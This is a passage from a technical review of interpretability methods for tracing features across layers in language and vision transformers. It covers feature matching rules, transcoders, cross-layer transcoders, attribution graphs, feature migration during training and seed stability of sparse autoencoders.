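Accuracy depends heavily on the rule used to match features between layers. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, switching from distances between directions to optimal transport raised accuracy from 17% to 59%. The network and the dictionaries were the same, so most of the failures under the first rule came from the rule itself.

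In GPT-2 the rules were much closer. A likely reason is that its dictionaries describe the residual stream, where directions carry over from layer to layer, while the Gemma dictionaries describe MLP outputs, which contain only what each layer adds.

The matching rule's errors also accumulate along a chain. If each step from layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2 had the same 66.2% chance of success as the first, all six steps would succeed about 8% of the time, close to the 7.8% in the table. Matching layer 5 directly to layer 11 with the same rule found 20%. Many features that seem to disappear along a chain are therefore still present, but the rule failed to match them correctly at some step.

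A rule can also be tested on features whose meaning is known. Cao and colleagues used features that are active when Gemma adds two digits. Plotting a feature's values for all 100 sums reveals its meaning. A feature for "the first number is 5" is active in a single row of the plot. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match ranked those from optimal transport well above the others. All the features came from one layer, so drift in the network could not have caused the mistakes.

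Researchers can isolate the dictionary's contribution by comparing two dictionaries trained on the same layer. For this case, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that how similar two features' directions are does not limit how similar their activation profiles are, or vice versa, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly.

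For example, one dictionary might have a single feature for numbers, while another has separate features for dates and prices that share the same direction (a cosine of 1) but are never active together. If one of these accounts for a fraction $m$ of the number feature's squared activity, the similarity between its activation profile and the number feature's is $\sqrt m$. If dates account for 80% and prices for 20%, the similarities are 0.89 and 0.45, so a rule that requires at least 0.5 would match the date feature to the number feature and treat the price feature as new.

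A dictionary can also make a feature's meaning seem to change when the network's representation has not. This happens in absorption, where a general feature switches off wherever a more specific one is active. For example, if an "animal" feature does not activate for zebras because the zebra feature already includes "animal", the "animal" feature seems to have narrowed in meaning.

In practice, features from different dictionaries correspond to different degrees. In a small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two features from different dictionaries that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". They assigned each feature's activity to its best counterparts in the other dictionary. Nearly 99% of the first feature's activity went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's total, so how closely the two match depends on which one the comparison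 starts from.

The settings used to train the dictionaries also affect how well features match between layers. Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matching features in Gemma's first layers, where the dictionaries they used for layers 2, 3 and 4 averaged 141, 59 and 125 active features per token. When they chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's activity much better, so at least part of the apparent change in features came from the dictionaries.

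Shi and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around one direction. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the network's output and its later activity used two.

Showing that the network rewrote a feature requires evidence that doesn't depend on matching features between dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on a single MLP comes closest, because it uses one crosscoder for the activity before and after the MLP. Stronger evidence would come from a direct intervention. A researcher could add a feature's direction to the residual stream and measure how later activity shifts, with and without blocking the next MLP's response. If the feature's direction changes only when the MLP's response isn't blocked, the MLP is rewriting the feature.

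Even a feature whose direction changes between layers can be easy to follow if the change is known. In the transformer whose concept directions all turned by about 29 degrees per layer, three turns in the same plane could reduce a feature's cosine with its original direction to about 0.05, but undoing the rotation would recover the match.

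## Cross-layer circuits and moving features in vision transformers

Vision transformers also have a residual stream, so methods for following features through language models should work on them too. Crosscoders and matched dictionaries mostly show which features are present at each layer. To find out how an MLP turns one feature into another, researchers use a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that approximates the MLP.

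### From an MLP to a dot product

Suppose one sparse autoencoder finds a stripe feature before an MLP and another finds a zebra feature after it. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so the stripe feature's effect on the zebra feature differs from image to image. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example from language. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. It wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

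Their solution is to train a wide, sparse substitute for the MLP. If $x$ is what the MLP receives, the transcoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

This has the form of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output instead of its own input, by minimizing

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

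Each feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder weights $e_i$, which are a row of $W_e$, and writes to it along $d_i$. What feature $i$ writes stays in the stream as a separate term, so its direct contribution to a later feature $j$ has the same form as in a crosscoder:

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The value $f_i$ depends on the image, but the dot product is the same for every image.

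In an invented example with a two-dimensional stream, a stripe feature writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a horse-shape feature along (1, 0). A later zebra feature has encoder weights (1, 1) and an offset of −2. The dot products of these weights with the two directions are 1.4 for stripes and 1 for horse shape. If both features have the value 1, the zebra feature's value is 1.4 + 1 − 2 = 0.4. If only one is present, the sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0. A striped shirt with a stripe value of 1.2 contributes only 1.68, so the zebra feature stays at 0. The weights therefore give the whole rule, including the requirement that both parts be present, while the links in Kowal and colleagues' concept graphs left that requirement out.

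The dot product covers only the direct route between two features at the same token. Attention heads can also carry a feature from one image patch to another, and a normalization step rescales the stream before each MLP. Researchers can fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values for a single input. All the routes between features are then linear, and the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as links between features, from the input to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed such graphs for an 18-layer language model.

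In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to Gemma 3 4B, which takes both images and text. They add a node for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, so the graph also shows how much of the result its features don't explain.

### Cross-layer transcoders and how well they replace the network

An ordinary transcoder handles one MLP. If the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 all add to the same feature, four transcoders may each need a copy of it. A cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* also introduced, lets a feature read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $z_i$ contains the feature values at layer $i$, the prediction for the MLP at layer $j$ is

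$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W^{i \to j}$$

Each pair of source layer $i$ and target layer $j$ with $i \le j$ has its own decoder $W^{i \to j}$, so a network with 12 layers has 78 decoders. A crosscoder feature may draw on both earlier and later layers, but a cross-layer transcoder feature is decoded only into its source layer and later ones.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained these dictionaries on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its final vector with vectors for the category names. That vector comes from the class token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches. The researchers replaced MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and ran the network on the results, so errors at one layer affected the next. The table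 gives the percentage accuracy for the version with 32-pixel patches and 128 active features per token.

| Images | Original network | Last five layers replaced, all tokens | All 12 layers replaced, class token only | All 12 layers replaced, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 51.1 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 68.9 |

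Replacing only the late layers did not lower performance, but replacing all the layers lowered it by 4 to 12 points. The version with 16-pixel patches lost less, between about 1 and 7 points. The dictionaries had learned from the original network's activity, so they had no training in handling their own earlier errors.

The good results in the middle columns are easier to achieve than they look. When only the class token goes through the transcoder, the original MLPs still process every patch, and attention passes their outputs to the class token. At the last layer, replacing the patches' MLP outputs does not change the classification, because the patches can no longer affect it. Replacing the same MLPs with their average output would show how much of the accuracy depends on the transcoder.

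The substitute can also match the original network's accuracy while giving different answers for some pictures. On CIFAR-100, replacing all the class token's MLP outputs changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the network chose a different category for 10.4% of the pictures. Replacing the patches' MLP outputs in the last five layers left accuracy the same but changed 15.0% of the answers. Replacing them in all 12 layers changed 35.2% of the answers. An attribution graph of the substitute could therefore explain a decision that the original network didn't make.

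### Credit for early layers

Chatzoudis and colleagues used the cross-layer decoders to divide each reconstructed MLP output among the layers that contributed to it. For patches, most of the contribution came from the layer itself, while for the class token it was spread over many earlier layers. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring contribution from the last layer's reconstruction lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four of 12 left it at 80.6%. The scores identified the important contributions less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 61.3% with all contributions, 59.7% without the top one and 60.0% with only the top four.

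These deletions test the parts of the transcoder, and the network may not have the same parts. The network's last MLP reads only the residual stream at the last layer. If the transcoder attributes that MLP's output to a layer-1 feature, the network may have used the feature directly, or it may have computed several other things from it first.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small logical model with a known circuit, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links and still match the model's behavior. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this replacement.

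Suppose a network computes "zebra" from stripes at layer 2 and "savanna" from "zebra" at layer 3. If every striped thing in the training images is a zebra, a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs with a single stripe feature at layer 1. It then needs one active feature instead of three, but its graph has no link from "zebra" to "savanna". Deleting "zebra" from the residual stream after layer 2 would reveal the mistake, because "savanna" would disappear in the network but the transcoder would still predict it.

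The wide spread of credit for CLIP's class token might partly come from such shortcuts. Ordinary transcoders can't skip layers in this way, so they are a useful check, and they replaced CLIP's MLPs about as well. When all layers and tokens were replaced, they were slightly more accurate on all three sets of images.

### Circuits for abstract concepts

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used one transcoder per layer to study concepts that have no appearance of their own. An icon for "angry", for example, might show a red face and flames. They propose that vision transformers recognize such concepts through concrete ones, as people do.

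They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced circuits for 3,000 of the icons in CLIP and in DINOv2. A third of the icons showed pictures without the concept's name, a third showed mainly the written name, and a third showed both. For each icon, the researchers started at the score for the abstract concept and worked backward, dividing each feature's credit among the positive contributions to it in proportion to their size. If a feature receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, the first two sources get three quarters and one quarter of its credit, and the third gets none. The researchers used a language model's list of what each icon showed, and named each feature after the listed things that correlated with its activity.

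In CLIP, features for colors and simple shapes received most of the credit throughout, but the share going to features for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. For icons that mainly showed a written word, the model often used a separate route from shapes to text. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which makes sense because DINOv2 was not trained on captions.

To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At the third of four noise levels, adding noise to the features that accounted for half the credit lowered the probability of the correct concept by a factor of about seven. Adding noise to matched random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller.

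This is good evidence that the tracing finds features that affect the answer. It's weaker evidence that "angry" depends on fire, because the noise affected many features at once and the labels could be wrong. The method only allowed labels for things in each icon, so a path through an icon with flames was fairly likely to include a feature named "fire". Human judges did find a specific relation between the concrete and abstract concepts in 74.6% of the links they could classify, compared with 22.9% for mismatched pairs. A direct test would delete only the fire feature and check whether later features for anger weaken while those for the face stay the same.

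Tracing only positive contributions also leaves out inhibition. InceptionV1's car detector needed negative weights to reject an upside-down car, and this kind of graph would not show those weights.

These transcoders were more faithful than the cross-layer ones. Replacing all 12 MLPs in CLIP with them lowered accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But they used 1,024 active features per token, eight times as many as Chatzoudis and colleagues used, in layers with only 768 dimensions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and versions of CLIP, but these transcoders were probably more faithful partly because they were less sparse. The circuit for a single icon contained 162 features on average.

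An attribution graph can end at a linear decoder instead of the network's answer, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for language models. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the features found only in a toxicity decoder's graph cut the decoder's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features found only in the next token's graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness. In a vision transformer, the same method could trace a "striped" decoder at each layer back to the features that make stripes readable there, which separate decoders can't do.

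### Features that move during training

All these circuits come from fully trained networks. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) asked whether a feature stays at the same depth while the network learns. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 epochs (passes through the images), once on ImageNet and once on a smaller set with ten broad categories. For each combination of layer and epoch they studied, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 960 features on the class token.

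They then took a feature from one pair, $A$, and searched for it in every other pair, $B$, with two scores. Both use the rank correlation $\rho$ between activation profiles:

- The transfer score applies $A$'s autoencoder, unchanged, to the activity at $B$ and compares the feature's new profile with its old one. It can miss a feature whose direction has changed.
- The rediscovery score compares the feature with all the features of $B$'s own autoencoder and keeps the best match. It tolerates a new direction, but it fails if $B$'s autoencoder didn't learn the feature.

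Because each score can miss a feature that the other finds, the researchers used the larger one:

$$r = \max\Big(\rho\big(z_k^A,\, z_k^{B \leftarrow A}\big),\ \max_j\, \rho\big(z_k^A,\, z_j^B\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_k^A$ is the original profile of feature $k$, $z_k^{B \leftarrow A}$ is its profile after the transfer, and $z_j^B$ is the profile of feature $j$ from $B$'s autoencoder. A feature counted as moving if the center of its similar layers shifted by more than one layer and the feature wasn't spread widely over the network.

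Few features moved toward deeper layers, never more than 4% from any starting point. More moved toward earlier layers, mostly in the first part of training, and the average shift reached about 2.5 layers where movement was strongest. Features in deep layers settled first. Those in early layers also became more stable, but less so.

The direction of movement fits what Fel and colleagues found in ResNet50, where the most important features became available at earlier layers as training went on. Taking the maximum could distort the result, though, because the two scores may favor different layers. In this invented example, the original feature comes from layer 6 at epoch 200:

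| Epoch | Layer | Transfer | Rediscovery | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The transfer score is highest at layer 5 in both epochs, and the rediscovery score is highest at layer 8 in both. But the highest score overall moves from layer 8 to layer 5, because the transfer scores rise as the network approaches the state in which the autoencoder learned the feature. The feature appears to have moved three layers, although each score peaks at the same layer in both epochs. Such a switch could go in either direction, so it doesn't by itself explain why most features moved toward earlier layers. Calculating the movement separately for each score would show how much of it depends on taking the maximum of the two.

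The rediscovery score is also the best of 960 possible matches, which can inflate it. Chance adds little, since even with the smaller set's 2,700 test images, the best of 960 unrelated profiles would correlate at only about 0.06. Related features are a bigger problem, because if $B$ has no feature for terriers, one for dogs in general may match well enough to make the terrier feature seem present.

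The learning rates used in training may also explain why deep layers settle first. Järve and colleagues trained the network with a learning rate that decays by a factor of 0.75 per layer. In the usual form of this method, each layer's learning rate is 0.75 times that of the layer above it, so the first of 12 layers has about 4% of the learning rate of the last. Early layers might keep changing for longer because they learn more slowly. Repeating the experiment with equal learning rates would test this.

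### Whether a retrained dictionary finds the same features

The rediscovery score assumes that two autoencoders will both find a feature if the network has it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this assumption in the simplest case, with autoencoders trained on the same images and the same layer of the same network. Only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights and the order of its training data, differed.

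Li paired the features of two autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. For each pair, Li deleted one feature from the layer's activity, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in the output, then did the same for its partner. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two changes, the error, summed over a set of images, is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1\rVert^2}$$

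A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so a partner that changes the output in the same direction but half as much barely passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each setting, including some from SigLIP, another model trained on pictures and captions.

| Network and layer | Features in each autoencoder | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) |
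| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features, so the passing pairs are real matches. But at layer 6, nearly 90% of features had no partner with the same effect.

From layer 6 to layer 11, the share rose from 12% to 41% with autoencoders of the same size. Li developed the test using the layer-11 setting, so that figure is less independent than the others. Halving the dictionary size at layer 11 raised the share to 70%. The layer-6 autoencoders were also denser, with 552 active features per token compared with 76 for the smaller ones at layer 11. The rise may therefore reflect how the autoencoders divided each layer's activity as well as a real difference between the layers.

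Layer 6 has more layers after it, which might seem to explain why small differences there grow into large ones at the output. But Li could predict nearly every result from what the two features added at the edited layer. Let $c$ be the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activation profiles and $r$ the ratio of the profiles' lengths. The error at the edited layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

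With $r = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the error is 2 − 1.71 = 0.29, so two features can agree closely on both direction and profile and still fail. At layer 6, a rule that applied the same limit of 0.25 to this error was wrong for only 34 of the 2,560 pairs, so most of the disagreement existed before the later layers ran.

Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures either. When Li replaced the single partner with a weighted sum of all the features in the second autoencoder, the number of passes at layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345.

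If just 12% of features have an equivalent when only the seed changes, we can learn little about the network from a low match rate between two layers. The figure would be different for the small network in the migration study, but the same problem applies to its features. Li tested autoencoders, but the nodes of an attribution graph may also depend on the transcoder's seed.

### Transcoders and regression between brain areas

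Like the regressions that predict IT from V4, a transcoder learns to predict a later stage from an earlier one, with limits on how it can make the prediction. Reduced-rank regression uses the same few weighted sums for every image, while a transcoder uses a different selection of its features for each image. The transcoder's ReLU also lets it express rules that a weighted sum can't, such as requiring both stripes and a horse shape.

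The main difference is how much the researcher can know about the connection. An MLP's output depends only on its input, and the transcoder receives that whole input, so any error comes from the transcoder and the researcher can measure it exactly. When V4 activity fails to predict an IT response, the cause might instead be noise, an unrecorded neuron or an input from another area.

Interventions are also much more precise in a network than in the brain. A researcher can delete one feature at one token, hold everything else fixed and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Silencing part of V4 would affect many features at once and disturb the areas connected to it.

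Complete recordings still leave the problem of indirect routes. A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step can predict well but get the path wrong, just as a regression from V4 to IT can when V2 drives both. In the network, though, researchers can delete the feature at the skipped layer to test whether the path runs through it.

Researchers could also use networks to test how reliable the regressions used on the brain are. They could take 200 units from each of two layers of a vision transformer, add realistic noise and fit a reduced-rank regression, as Semedo did for V1 and V2. They could then examine the network's weights and delete single features to find out what the later layer uses from the earlier one. If the regression missed much of this even in the network, a communication subspace fitted to a few hundred neurons in V4 and IT would be doubtful evidence about which concepts pass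 between those areas.
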